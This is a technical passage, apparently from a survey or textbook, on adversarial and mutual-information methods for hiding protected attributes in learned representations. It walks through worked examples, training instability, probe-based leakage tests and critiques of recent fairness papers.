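The conditional fairness bottleneck removes group information indirectly, by compressing Z for a decoder that already has S. Adversarial methods penalise leakage directly, by training a second network, the adversary, to predict S from Z while training the encoder to make that prediction fail. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2022) describes adversarial training as the basis of most practical methods.

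### An encoder, a predictor and an adversary

The idea is older than its use in fairness. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber trained networks to produce codes whose components could not predict one another. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied it to protected attributes. Their predictor r(y|z) estimates the outcome, their adversary q(s|z) estimates the group, and the loss is

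E[−log r(Y|Z)] + γ E[log q(S|Z)],

plus a weighted reconstruction error if the data holder expects other uses of Z. The encoder and predictor lower this loss. The adversary raises it, which means that it gives the true group a higher probability. Training alternates between the two:

1. Draw a batch of people and encode them.
2. Change the adversary by a small step that raises E[log q(S|Z)].
3. Draw another batch, and change the encoder and predictor by a small step that lowers the whole loss.

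Edwards and Storkey compared the method with Zemel and colleagues' prototypes on the Adult data and on about 100,000 hospital records, where the task was to predict readmission without regard to race. On each of five data splits, they trained 100 versions of each method with random settings and picked the version that maximized accuracy minus t times the parity gap, for values of t from 0 to 3. The adversarial method scored higher at every t on both datasets, and on the hospital records the difference was statistically significant up to about t = 2. These scores are based on one predictor's decisions, so they don't measure leakage.

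Later versions changed the decoder or the adversary. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) gives the decoder S as well as Z, as the fairness bottleneck does. Madras and colleagues replaced the adversary's log loss with an average error for each group, so the best possible adversary's score equals the largest parity gap that any decision based on Z could have. For equalized odds, their adversary also receives the outcome.

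### What the adversary's score measures

The log loss connects the method to mutual information. For any adversary q,

H(S) + E[log q(S|Z)] = I(Z;S) − E[D(P(S|Z) ‖ q(S|Z))].

The left side is a lower bound on the leakage, by the same reasoning as for the decoder in the previous section. It equals the leakage only if q gives the true probability of each group for every value of Z that occurs. Because H(S) does not depend on the encoder, an encoder trained against such an adversary minimises the leakage itself rather than a lower bound on it.

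Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, analyse this ideal case. They place no restriction on the adversary and limit the average distortion of the released data, so their problem has the same form as Calmon and Fawaz's privacy mapping. They also consider a family of losses with a parameter α. Setting α = 1 gives the log loss, and α = ∞ gives a loss that depends only on whether the adversary's best guess is right. For each α, the game minimises a corresponding version of mutual information.

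Kairouz and colleagues state that these measures are smallest only when Z and S are independent, so any α can serve as a proxy for demographic parity. That is true of the log loss but not of α = ∞ when the groups differ in size. In the earlier example where the best guess was "man" for both values of Z, an adversary scored on correct guesses does no better with Z than without it, although Z and S are dependent.

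A squared-error loss has a different weakness, which Sadeghi and colleagues demonstrate with simulated data. In part of their example, X is close to cos(πU/6) and S is sin(πU/6), where U is a standard normal variable. X nearly determines the size of S but not its sign, so the average of S given X is zero. An adversary that minimises squared error can't do better than predicting zero for everyone, so training does not push the encoder to hide anything. They extend this criticism to the log loss, which seems too broad. For an attribute with a few categories, the identity above shows that an unrestricted adversary with log loss detects every kind of dependence.

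### Why a low score certifies nothing

In practice, the adversary is a network of limited size, trained for a limited time. The encoder can therefore lower the adversary's score either by removing group information or by storing it in a form the adversary can't decode, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose the college's encoder places the four types on a line, with type 1 at 2, type 3 at 1, type 4 at −1 and type 2 at −2. The adversary is a logistic regression. Both groups are centred on zero, so the best slope is zero and the adversary gives everyone a 50% chance of belonging to group A.

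| Encoder | Lower bound from logistic regression (bits) | Leakage (bits) | About Y (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 0 | 0 | 0.0393 |
| Four points on a line | 0 | 1 | 0.0505 |

If the predictor is flexible enough to use all four points, minimizing the adversarial loss selects the encoder that reveals everything, for every value of γ. An adversary that also received the square of Z would identify every person's group. The attacks on the COMPAS data in the previous section showed a similar gap between logistic regression and a random forest.

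Leakage can be large even when a lower bound on it is small, but a small upper bound guarantees that the leakage is small.

Edwards and Storkey prove that a classifier's parity gap on the sample cannot exceed the largest gap that any member of the adversary's class can produce. This guarantee covers only classifiers within that class, and only if training has found its best member. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) acknowledges that a strong adversary may recover what a weak one missed, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength. That would raise the lower bound on what can be recovered, but would not provide an upper bound.

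### Why training may not settle

The simplest game of this kind has one number on each side. The encoder chooses a to minimise f(a,b) = ab, and the adversary chooses b to maximise it. The solution is a = b = 0. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time,

a′ = a − ηb and b′ = b + ηa.

The squared distance from the solution becomes

(a − ηb)² + (b + ηa)² = (1 + η²)(a² + b²),

because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), which is above 1 for any step size. At η = 0.1 the growth is only 0.5% a step, but after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as when they started. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it.

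The growth stops if the players take turns, so that the adversary responds to a′ instead of a. The quantity a² + b² − ηab then never changes, so for η below 2 the players circle the solution forever at a roughly constant distance.

Adversarial training has nearly this form close to its solution. Suppose group A is at +a and group B at −a on a line, and the adversary is a logistic curve centered at zero with slope b. When a and b are small, the adversary's average log-likelihood is about −0.69 + ab/2 nats. The example ignores the predictor's loss, and real networks have many more parameters, so it shows only what can go wrong.

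The circling corresponds to a stale adversary, one trained on representations that the encoder no longer produces. Suppose Z is the group label and the adversary gives the true group a 90% probability. The lower bound on leakage is then 0.85 bits. If the encoder swaps the two labels before the adversary adjusts, the bound falls to −2.3 bits, even though the leakage is one bit throughout. Once the adversary has adjusted, the encoder can swap the labels back.

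An adversary that is too good causes a different problem, because the encoder gets the weakest signal when Z leaks the most. The slope of log q(s|z) with respect to the adversary's log-odds for the true group is 1 − q(s|z), which is 0.5 when the adversary is guessing and 0.001 when it gives the true group a 99.9% probability. An untrained adversary provides a strong enough signal, but in an arbitrary direction.

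Edwards and Storkey call this balance the key issue and offer no formal guarantee of convergence. They found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90%, and to pause the encoder when that accuracy fell below about 60%. Such thresholds need to account for group sizes, though. On the Adult dataset, always guessing "man" is right 67% of the time, so an adversary that has learned nothing may never trigger the 60% threshold.

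The results are also sensitive to the weight on the adversary. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the highest weight raised the error sharply and barely improved parity. Sadeghi and colleagues found that adversarial results on US census data varied widely between random seeds, which they attribute to the instability of the game between encoder and adversary.

### Upper bounds as training losses

One remedy is to replace the lower bound with an upper bound. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, define one that compares true pairs of Z and S with random pairs. Let S′ be the group of another person, drawn independently of Z. Their bound is

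CLUB = E[log P(S|Z)] − E[log P(S′|Z)].

Expanding both terms gives

CLUB = I(Z;S) + D(P(Z)P(S) ‖ P(Z,S)),

so it is never below the leakage, and it equals the leakage only when both are zero. It can be very loose. If Z is a label that matches the person's group 90% of the time, with equally large groups, the leakage is 0.53 bits and CLUB is 1.27 bits, more than the one bit that S contains. When Z determines S, CLUB is infinite. For small leakage it is about twice the true value, which is accurate enough for training.

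The formula needs P(S|Z), which is unknown, so Cheng and colleagues fit a network q(s|z) and use it instead. They call the result vCLUB. It equals

I(Z;S) − E[D(P(S|Z) ‖ q(S|Z))] + D(P(Z)P(S) ‖ P(Z)q(S|Z)).

The middle term is the fitting error. vCLUB is an upper bound only if the last term is at least as large as the fitting error, meaning that q describes the true pairs at least as well as it does the random pairs. Otherwise, vCLUB underestimates the leakage by at most the fitting error. Cheng and colleagues argue that a large enough network will make this error small.

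The leakage is therefore always at most vCLUB plus the fitting error. The same error separates the adversary's score from the leakage, so vCLUB can't certify a limit on the leakage either unless we know how large that error can be. For the four points on a line, the fitted logistic regression outputs 50% for everyone, so vCLUB is zero even though the leakage is one bit.

vCLUB does help with weak gradients. With two equally large groups, it is half the average log-odds that q gives to the true group over the other. Its slope with respect to those log-odds is always ½, however confident q becomes. It doesn't help with a stale q, since the encoder can still push vCLUB below zero by swapping labels.

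Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, use vCLUB in a method that also guards against small malicious changes to the input. They state that the leakage is at most the smallest vCLUB over all choices of q, without Cheng and colleagues' condition. This can't be right, because leakage is never negative, yet vCLUB is −1.6 bits if Z is the group label and q gives the wrong group a 90% probability. For privacy, they finally train the encoder to minimize E[log q(S|Z)] against the best q. This is the ordinary adversarial game, so its value is still a lower bound.

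### A dictionary in place of the bound

*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) compares CLUB with a different estimator. Its model detects glaucoma from eye scans and clinical notes, and the image features are meant to be independent of race, gender, ethnicity and language. The method learns a dictionary of 64 reference vectors and gives each image 64 weights that sum to one, with larger weights on the vectors closest to the image's features. It treats the weights as the probabilities of a discrete variable C, averages them within each group, and computes I(C;S) from the averages. The method also uses an adversary alongside this estimator.

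The table gives averages over the four attributes, with standard deviations over three random seeds. Gaps are in percentage points. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with glaucoma above a randomly chosen patient without it.

| Estimator | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUB | 8.2 ± 4.0 | 11.8 ± 6.5 | 73.1 ± 1.2 |
| Dictionary | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 2.4 | 74.0 ± 3.0 |
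| Dictionary, half the weight | 10.7 ± 2.1 | 13.2 ± 3.9 | 70.4 ± 3.9 |
| Dictionary, twice the weight | 6.9 ± 2.9 | 12.7 ± 6.1 | 75.2 ± 0.7 |

Elhabebe and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is more effective and more stable. The evidence for this is weak, because the ranges overlap and halving the dictionary's weight changes the gaps more than switching to CLUB does. They tuned the weights with a search on the dictionary version, then ran CLUB with the same configuration. The comparison also doesn't measure how well anyone could recover the attributes from the features.

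They also argue, correctly, that minimising a lower bound on mutual information doesn't guarantee any reduction in leakage, but the dictionary has the same weakness. C depends on S only through Z, so by the data-processing inequality I(C;S) is itself a lower bound on I(Z;S). Features can differ between groups in ways that leave the 64 average weights unchanged. Estimating I(C;S) from batches of 32 images adds an upward error. If a batch contains a single Spanish speaker, that patient's weights become the group's average, and the estimate is above zero even when the features are independent of language.

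### Solving the adversary's problem exactly

The spiral in the game f(a,b) = ab disappears if the adversary pays a price for large values of b. With

f(a,b) = ab − ½b²,

the adversary's best response is b = a. Substituting it leaves the encoder with ½a², an ordinary function to minimise. Even simultaneous gradient steps now converge for any η below 1, and at η = 0.1 the distance shrinks by about 4.6% a step on average. Noise in the representation has a similar effect. In the logistic example above, noise of standard deviation σ subtracts about σ²b²/8 from the adversary's log-likelihood.

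The same substitution works whenever the adversary's best response has a formula. For a linear adversary with squared error, least squares gives the weights directly. SARL, a method from an earlier paper by Sadeghi and others, uses this to find the global optimum of the game. Its adversary is always the best response to the current encoder, but it can detect only linear dependence, so it would fail on the example of four points on a line.

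Sadeghi and colleagues extend the approach with kernels, functions k(x,x′) that measure how similar two inputs are. Each coordinate of their representation is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

Z_j = Σ_i θ_ji k(x_i, X).

Their dependence measure, Dep(Z,S), adds up the squared covariances between each coordinate of Z and a large set of functions of S. They maximise

(1 − λ) Dep(Z,Y) − λ Dep(Z,S),

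while keeping the coordinates uncorrelated and equally variable, apart from a small adjustment for numerical stability. Covariances are linear in the weights θ, so their squares are quadratic. Maximising a quadratic function under this kind of constraint is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves globally. There is no game and no need for restarts.

In the college example, with S and Y treated as ordinary numbers, the best single coordinate approaches the pairing as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.9, its values for types 1 and 3 differ by about 0.001. Its covariance with the group is tiny, but anyone who receives the exact values can still identify the group, so the leakage is a full bit. Rounding the values would remove the leakage.

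Adding a second coordinate can do more damage. Sadeghi and colleagues take the best number of coordinates to be the number of eigenvalues that are zero or above. This includes the crossing encoder, whose eigenvalue is exactly zero because it is uncorrelated with both the group and the outcome. The pairing and the crossing together identify a person's type. The measure does not detect this because it is computed for each coordinate separately, and rounding would not help. Counting only eigenvalues above zero would avoid the problem here.

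Sadeghi and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that Z and the functions of S are close to jointly normal, so that Dep(Z,S) detects every kind of dependence. They justify this by arguing that low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to look normal. If the assumption fails, Dep(Z,S) detects only differences in the average of Z. When S has two values, a function of S also has at most two, so joint normality can't hold exactly. The method then amounts to giving both groups the same average on every coordinate.

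The experiments used two sets of census records, from Washington and New York, and about 200,000 celebrity photographs. In the census data, the outcome was employment and the protected attribute was age. The kernel encoder gave better trade-offs between accuracy and parity than adversarial training on all three datasets. SARL did as well as the kernel encoder on the photographs, where both the outcome and the protected attribute are categories.

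An exact solution takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples. Sadeghi and colleagues reduced this time by approximating the kernel with up to 5,000 random features. They considered kernels unsuitable for raw images, so they first trained an ordinary network on the photographs and used its features as X. The closed form therefore suits tabular data best, provided the designer checks the result with a non-linear attack.

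### Penalties with a convergence proof

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, prove convergence for training in small batches, but for a penalty on predictions instead of representations. They measure the dependence between a prediction Ŷ and the group by

R(Ŷ;S) = Σ_j Σ_s P(Ŷ=j, S=s)² / [P(Ŷ=j) P(S=s)] − 1,

which they call exponential Rényi mutual information. It is zero exactly when demographic parity holds, and it is an upper bound on I(Ŷ;S) in nats. For a college that predicted every outcome perfectly, and so admitted 30% of group A and 20% of group B, R is 0.0133 and the mutual information is 0.0067 nats.

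The division by P(Ŷ=j) makes R hard to estimate from a small batch. If a designer applies the formula to a batch of one person, the result is zero however unfair the model is. Lowy and colleagues remove the division by introducing a number w for each pair of prediction and group. Each term of the sum is the maximum over w of

2w P(Ŷ=j, S=s)/√P(S=s) − w² P(Ŷ=j).

Both probabilities involving Ŷ are now averages over people, so any random batch gives an unbiased estimate of the slope. The numbers w serve as the adversary, and the term −w² P(Ŷ=j) is the same kind of penalty on large values that stabilised the toy game.

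Their convergence proof assumes that the loss and the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, that every group appears in the data, and that the probability of every prediction stays above a fixed minimum μ throughout training. Under these assumptions, training with any batch size, even one, reaches a point where the expected slope is at most ε after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁵. Halving ε therefore takes up to 32 times as much computation. Without the assumption about μ, the exponent rises from 5 to 8. As with the solvers for a known distribution, training converges to a stationary point that may not be the best one.

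When Lowy and colleagues trained logistic regression on Adult, their method gave almost the same trade-off with batches of four people as with the full dataset. With batches of one, none of the competing methods beat a crude baseline that replaces a random share of predictions with the majority outcome. Lowy and colleagues also deleted the recorded sex of 90% of the training sample, leaving about 3,000 people with a known group. Their method then did slightly worse, while the others barely beat the baseline. This is useful for organisations that know the protected attribute of only some of their customers, as long as the data are missing at random.

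*Dr. FERMI* (2023), a follow-up designed to withstand changes in the data distribution, bounds the penalty R at the global optimum. A model that guesses a yes-or-no outcome at random has a penalty of zero and a log loss of 0.693 nats. If the training loss is the log loss plus λR, its value at the global optimum is therefore at most 0.693, so R is at most 0.693/λ. At λ = 100 and with equally large groups, the acceptance rates then differ by at most 8.3 percentage points. The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the global optimum, but one can compute R for the trained model.

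This limit applies to decisions drawn at random from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a 51% chance of repaying and everyone in group B a 49% chance. R is only 0.0004, but a bank that lends to everyone above 50% accepts all of group A and nobody from group B.

The method can also be extended to protect the training records. In *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, Lowy, Gupta and Razaviyayn (2022) add random noise to the updates of both the model and the numbers w, so that the trained model satisfies a relaxed form of differential privacy for the protected attributes in the training data. They prove that the method still converges to an approximate stationary point. On several benchmark datasets, their method's parity violation at a given accuracy was on average about 80% lower than an earlier private method's.

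A penalty on Ŷ doesn't hide S from anyone who receives the features behind the prediction. But the same penalty could apply to a representation with few values, such as Zemel and colleagues' prototypes. The rewriting doesn't require Ŷ to be a prediction, so P(z|x) can replace the model's output probabilities. The penalty would then be an upper bound on I(Z;S) for the training data, and it wouldn't depend on a fitted network whose error is unknown. The representation would have to be coarse, because every value of Z must stay common enough for the proof to apply and for the estimates to hold for new people.

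## Testing what a representation still reveals

After training the encoder, researchers check for group information left in Z by training new classifiers, called probes, to predict S from Z. They need this test because neither a variational loss nor an adversary's score during training shows how much is left. If a probe beats chance on new people, Z leaks information about S, but a probe's failure is much weaker evidence that Z hides S, because a better probe might have succeeded.

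### A test procedure

Several recent studies follow parts of the procedure below, though few follow all of it.

1. Set aside people whom the encoder never saw in training. Use some of them to train the probes and the rest to score them, and keep all records of one person on the same side.
2. Freeze the encoder and compute Z exactly as the data holder would release it, including any noise or rounding.
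3. Train new probes of several kinds, such as logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a neural network with several layers.
4. Tune each probe on part of its training data.
5. Score each probe by balanced accuracy, which is the share of each group that it classifies correctly, averaged over the groups.
6. Run the same probes on the raw X, and on Z with the group labels shuffled.
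7. Repeat everything, including the encoder's training, with several random seeds, and report the strongest probe.

Balanced accuracy can reveal a leak that plain accuracy misses, as in the earlier example where the best guess was "man" for both values of Z. A probe that guesses "woman" for one value and "man" for the other is right for 59% of men and 68% of women. Its balanced accuracy is 64%, well above the 50% expected from chance.

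Comparing a probe's scores on the raw data X and the representation Z shows how much the encoder removed. A score of 60% on Z is a large improvement if the probe scored 95% on X, but no improvement if it scored 60% there too. Training a probe on shuffled labels shows what it scores when there is nothing to find. With 2,500 test people in two equal groups, random error can easily shift a score by two percentage points.

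In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) apply a strict version of this test to face recognition. They use four families of probe and report the highest balanced accuracy. The highest of several noisy scores tends to exceed 50% even when nothing leaks, so they count anything up to 52.5% as near chance for gender. They also found that a poorly set up probe can miss a leak. On one set of bunched representations, a deep network without standardised inputs or equal group weighting put every test image in the majority class.

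### Leakage depends on the attacker's models

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a precise meaning to what a probe measures. Let V be the family of models that an attacker may use, where each model f gives a probability to every group. The uncertainty that remains for this attacker after seeing Z is the lowest average log loss in the family:

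H_V(S|Z) = min over f in V of E[−log f(S|Z)].

H_V(S) is the same quantity for models that ignore Z. The usable information is the difference,

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z).

The family V must allow a model to ignore Z, so the usable information I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible model, I_V equals the leakage I(Z;S). For ordinary probes, which can output any fixed set of group probabilities, I_V is at most I(Z;S), and adding models to V never lowers it.

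The earlier encoder that placed the four college types on a line gives logistic regression no usable information from Z alone, but one bit from Z and its square together. Xu and colleagues give encryption as a more extreme case. An encrypted message carries as much mutual information about its subject as the plain text does, but almost none of it is usable without the key.

Decryption creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for I_V. A regulator therefore gets much less assurance from zero usable information than from zero leakage, which guarantees that no later processing of Z will reveal the protected attribute. If Z has zero usable information for logistic regression, squaring a column may still reveal the attribute to the same kind of model. Xu and colleagues also note that usable information generally lacks a chain rule, so the identities in the earlier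 sections do not apply to it.

In return, one can estimate usable information from a sample with a guarantee. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, the error with N people is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N),

where R measures how well the family can fit random labels. The guarantee is loose at ordinary sample sizes. If no model gives a group less than a 1% probability, B is 4.6. With 10,000 people and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.25 nats, more than a third of the 0.69 nats in a yes-or-no attribute.

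Xu and colleagues tested representations against attackers that used a different family of models from the one the designer trained against. They used the Adult, German credit and Heritage Health data with three families: a weighted vote among training examples, a two-layer network and a three-layer network. Each representation usually leaked least to the family it was trained against and more to the others. One representation trained against the weighted vote looked evenly mixed in a plot, but a two-layer network still recovered the protected attribute with an AUC of 0.857, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

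### Why a one-to-one network removes nothing

Cerrato and colleagues prove that a large class of encoders cannot remove any group information at all. Suppose a deterministic network's layers are one-to-one, which means that different inputs always give different outputs. Then at every layer

I(Z;S) = I(X;S).

A one-to-one map only relabels the values of X and leaves their probabilities unchanged. For discrete data, therefore, H(Z) = H(X) and H(Z,S) = H(X,S), and

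I(Z;S) = H(Z) + H(S) − H(Z,S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S) = I(X;S).

This proof does not work as written for continuous data, because rescaling alone can change the entropies. The data-processing inequality gives the same result. Since Z is a function of X, I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;S), and since X is also a function of Z, I(X;S) ≤ I(Z;S), so the two are equal.

Cerrato and colleagues assume only that each layer's activation function, such as tanh, is one-to-one. That is not quite enough, because the layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which can lose information. A zero weight can remove a feature, and a layer that turns two continuous features into one number must give some different inputs the same output. If one feature depends on S and the other is pure noise, a tanh layer that keeps only the noise reveals nothing about S. The theorem is still a serious warning for records with finitely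 many possible values. For almost any choice of weights, even a layer with a single output gives each distinct record its own number, and training is unlikely to reach the exceptions by accident.

An encoder can avoid the theorem's conclusion by adding noise, rounding its output, or using layers that merge inputs. Suppose a network places types 1 and 3 at 1.0001 and 1.0000, and types 2 and 4 at −1.0001 and −1.0000. Its output is almost the same as the pairing encoder's, but it still reveals everyone's group. The table shows the effect of adding one more step.

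| Final step | Leakage (bits) | About Y (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.0505 |
| ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero | 0.5 | 0.0433 |
| Rounding to one decimal place | 0 | 0.0393 |
| Normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 | 0.0000002 | 0.0393 |

Merging inputs is hard to learn by ordinary training. A deterministic encoder can group the four types in only 15 ways, so leakage takes at most 15 values. A small change in the weights usually leaves the grouping unchanged, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. Rounding also limits the theorem in practice. In double precision, for instance, a sigmoid returns exactly 1 for every input above about 37, merging them. But double precision easily distinguishes 1.0001 from 1.0000.

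The theorem does not imply that a probe will succeed. In this example, most probes would detect only the two clusters, at 1 and −1, and score close to 50%, even though the fourth decimal place reveals the group. The encoder has made the group information hard to extract but has not removed it, and a recipient who knows how the encoder works may find it immediately.

### Eight methods and 110,000 attacks

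To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Cerrato and colleagues attacked eight methods on six datasets: COMPAS, Adult, German credit, a bank's marketing records, and US census records from Alaska and from Hawaii. They chose the two states because automated model search predicted race there much better than linear models did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

For each method and dataset, they split the data 15 times, with two thirds for training. On each split they tried 100 random configurations with three-fold cross-validation and kept the one that predicted the outcome best. They then retrained it with 11 values of the fairness weight γ, from 0 to 1, in the loss

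(1 − γ) · prediction loss + γ · fairness loss.

The search accounts for 8 × 6 × 15 × 100 × 3 = 216,000 of the roughly 225,000 model fits. Finally, they took the second-to-last layer as Z and gave it to AutoML, software that tries and tunes many kinds of classifier. AutoML trained on the representations of people in the training set and predicted S for the held-out third. This took about 110,000 further fits, about 14 per representation.

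| Method | Output | Recovery of S by AutoML |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Random bits | Close to chance at high γ |
| DetBinaryMI | Rounded, without noise | Close to chance at high γ |
| Variational fair autoencoder | Noisy numbers | Close to chance at high γ |
| Moyer and colleagues' method | Noisy numbers | Close to chance at high γ |
| Adversarial classifier | Exact numbers | Well above chance at many or all γ |
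| Invertible network (NVP) | Exact numbers | Well above chance at many or all γ |
| Zemel and colleagues' prototypes | Exact numbers | Well above chance at many or all γ |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Exact numbers | Well above chance at many or all γ |

BinaryMI treats the units of a layer as random binary variables, so it can compute their mutual information with S directly. DetBinaryMI rounds the units instead of sampling them, and its success suggests that the randomness is unnecessary. Deep Domain Confusion penalises differences between the groups' distributions of Z. NVP gathers group information into one variable and sets that variable to zero, so its mapping is not one-to-one, but its representations still revealed group information on every dataset.

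Decisions based on these representations gave little indication that the representations still revealed protected attributes. The methods had similar trade-offs between accuracy and parity, and the adversarial classifier made fair decisions on COMPAS even though its representation still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues explain that when the protected attribute S and the outcome Y are correlated, a classifier can satisfy parity just by predicting Y badly.

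Cerrato and colleagues overstate the results when they treat them as experimental confirmation of the theorem. An adversarial classifier with ReLU layers, which the theorem does not cover, leaked in much the same way. The methods also differ in much more than noise and rounding. The original prototype method assigns people to prototypes at random, but the software used in the experiments returns exact numbers, so the prototype row tests the software more than the original idea. At γ = 1 the loss no longer includes prediction, so a method can hide S by discarding all information.

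The success of the variational fair autoencoder also conflicts with the results of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, whose random forest recovered race from it almost perfectly on COMPAS. Differences in code, settings or what was released could explain this. Data holders should therefore test the encoder they plan to use instead of relying on a published result for a method of the same name.

### Linear probes at chance

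Studies from 2026 show the same problem in much larger models. Öztürk and colleagues worked with embeddings, the lists of 512 numbers that a face recognition system uses to compare faces. One method they tested, LEACE, changes the embeddings as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from predicting the attribute. They trained their probes on one photo collection and tested them on different people in another. The table gives balanced accuracy for gender.

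| Embedding | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 95.8% |
| After LEACE | 48.0% | 96.0% |

After LEACE is applied, the linear probe predicts gender no better than chance, as intended, but the neural network recovers it as well as before. With only a linear probe, we would have missed that the embeddings still reveal almost everyone's gender.

*FairSplit* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a method that divides an image embedding into a "fair" part and a "sensitive" part. With features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, linear probes predicted the protected attribute from the fair part with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 64%. A nonlinear probe recovered the attribute in every setting, so the paper claims only to reduce the fair part's dependence on it. In *FairNVT* (2026), attackers with extra hidden layers also recovered more of the attribute.

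Some recent work still relies on linear probes. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares them on raw features and on embeddings, which is good practice, and reports that the AUC for the protected attribute fell to 0.542. It takes this as evidence that adversarial training removed the information selectively, but linear probes alone cannot distinguish removal from the kind of change that LEACE makes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) goes further by equating dependence between Z and S with prediction above chance. Prediction above chance does imply dependence, but Z and S can still be dependent when a probe fails.

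Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much information about a protected attribute nonlinear probes can still recover after earlier erasure methods. They used representations from the language model BERT, erasing gender from those of short biographies and race from those of two sets of social media posts. The table shows how many percentage points above chance the strongest probe scored after the best earlier method.

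| Data | BERT tuned for the task | BERT left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, with mentions as the task | 12 | 12 |
| Posts, with sentiment as the task | 13 | 9 |
| Biographies, with profession as the task | 14 | 8 |

Some of those earlier methods were nonlinear. Two of them map the data into a kernel's feature space and erase S linearly there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this does not account for attackers who use a nonlinear model in that space.

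Their own method, Obliviator, alternates between two steps. First, a network reduces a kernel measure of dependence like that of Sadeghi and colleagues, but computed over many functions of Z instead of its coordinates. Then, solving an eigenvalue problem emphasizes task information without restoring any covariance with S. Over repeated rounds, the strongest probe's accuracy fell close to chance on all three tasks. Obliviator kept more task accuracy than the earlier methods at every level of erasure, in curves computed from five runs.

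This is the most encouraging result among the 2026 studies, with two reservations. Akbari and colleagues define chance as the share of the largest group and measure plain accuracy, which can hide a leak when the groups differ in size. Also, Obliviator's encoder is deterministic and does not round, so if it gives every text its own representation, the mutual information with the protected attribute has not changed, and the result applies only to usable information.

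### Fresh probes against the training adversary

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sex, tissue, measuring platform and source study. They used five public datasets and updated the adversary five times for every two updates that trained the encoder to hide these attributes. The hiding appeared to work during training, because the adversary's loss rose and levelled off and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes.

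A new logistic regression, trained afterwards, still recovered all four attributes better than it did with shuffled labels. Its balanced accuracy mostly fell as the adversary's weight increased, but not steadily, and the signal never disappeared. Paul and colleagues suggest limited adversary capacity as one cause. That seems unlikely to explain the information a logistic regression can find, because their adversary was a network with several hidden layers. It seems more likely that the adversary didn't keep up with changes in the encoder during training.

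Öztürk and colleagues found a similar gap in one variant of their method. The classifier used in training predicted gender with at most 51.8% balanced accuracy, but a new neural network reached at least 62.2% on the same models. They conclude that chance-level accuracy from a classifier trained together with the encoder is not evidence that the encoder removed the information. Noise probably also contributed, because the training classifier received noisy samples while the stored representation was the noise-free average. This is why step 2 of the procedure requires testing Z exactly as released. The same mistake is easy to make with the variational encoders described earlier, by releasing the mean μ(x) instead of the noisy z.

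### The attacker's data and the released vector

The main version of TEMPER, Öztürk and colleagues' method, compresses each embedding with a linear map trained to keep a gender classifier uncertain. Low accuracy in predicting gender means little unless the system can still recognise people, so they also measured how often it accepted genuine pairs (two images of the same person) when set to wrongly accept one in a thousand pairs of different people. With TEMPER, the system accepted 82.4% of genuine pairs while gender prediction was near chance, compared with 97.6% of genuine pairs for the original embeddings.

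Compression alone hides some of the gender information. Keeping only the 22 main directions of variation, without using any gender labels, lowered the strongest probe's accuracy from 96.0% to 58.4%, and the system still accepted 82.3% of genuine pairs. Adding this kind of comparison to the test procedure is useful because it separates the effect of the fairness method from the effect of losing detail.

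How well an attacker could predict ethnicity depended on the attacker's training data. With four groups, chance is 25%. For one TEMPER setting, probes trained on the original photo collection reached 36.2% accuracy, while probes trained on other people from the test collection reached 53.4%. None of the tested settings kept the second group of probes near chance. A data holder should therefore train probes on data as close as possible to what a recipient might have.

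If a representation identifies a person whose gender is fixed, it also determines that person's gender, and no training can prevent this. An attacker who already has a labelled photo of someone can match it to the stored embedding. Öztürk and colleagues therefore test only on people the attacker has never seen.

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests vectors that a language model produces while summarising hospital records. Hospitals might store such vectors for search or auditing even when access to the records is restricted. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an adversary so that one vector, the model's internal state at the last word of the prompt, would hide the patient's recorded race. They trained probes to predict race on 20,000 records and tested them on 2,500. The five racial groups were equally common, so chance accuracy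 is 20%.

| Vector | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Last word, fine-tuned without the adversary | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| Last word, with the adversary | 20.3% | 20.6% |
| Average over all words, with the adversary | 32% | 27–33% |

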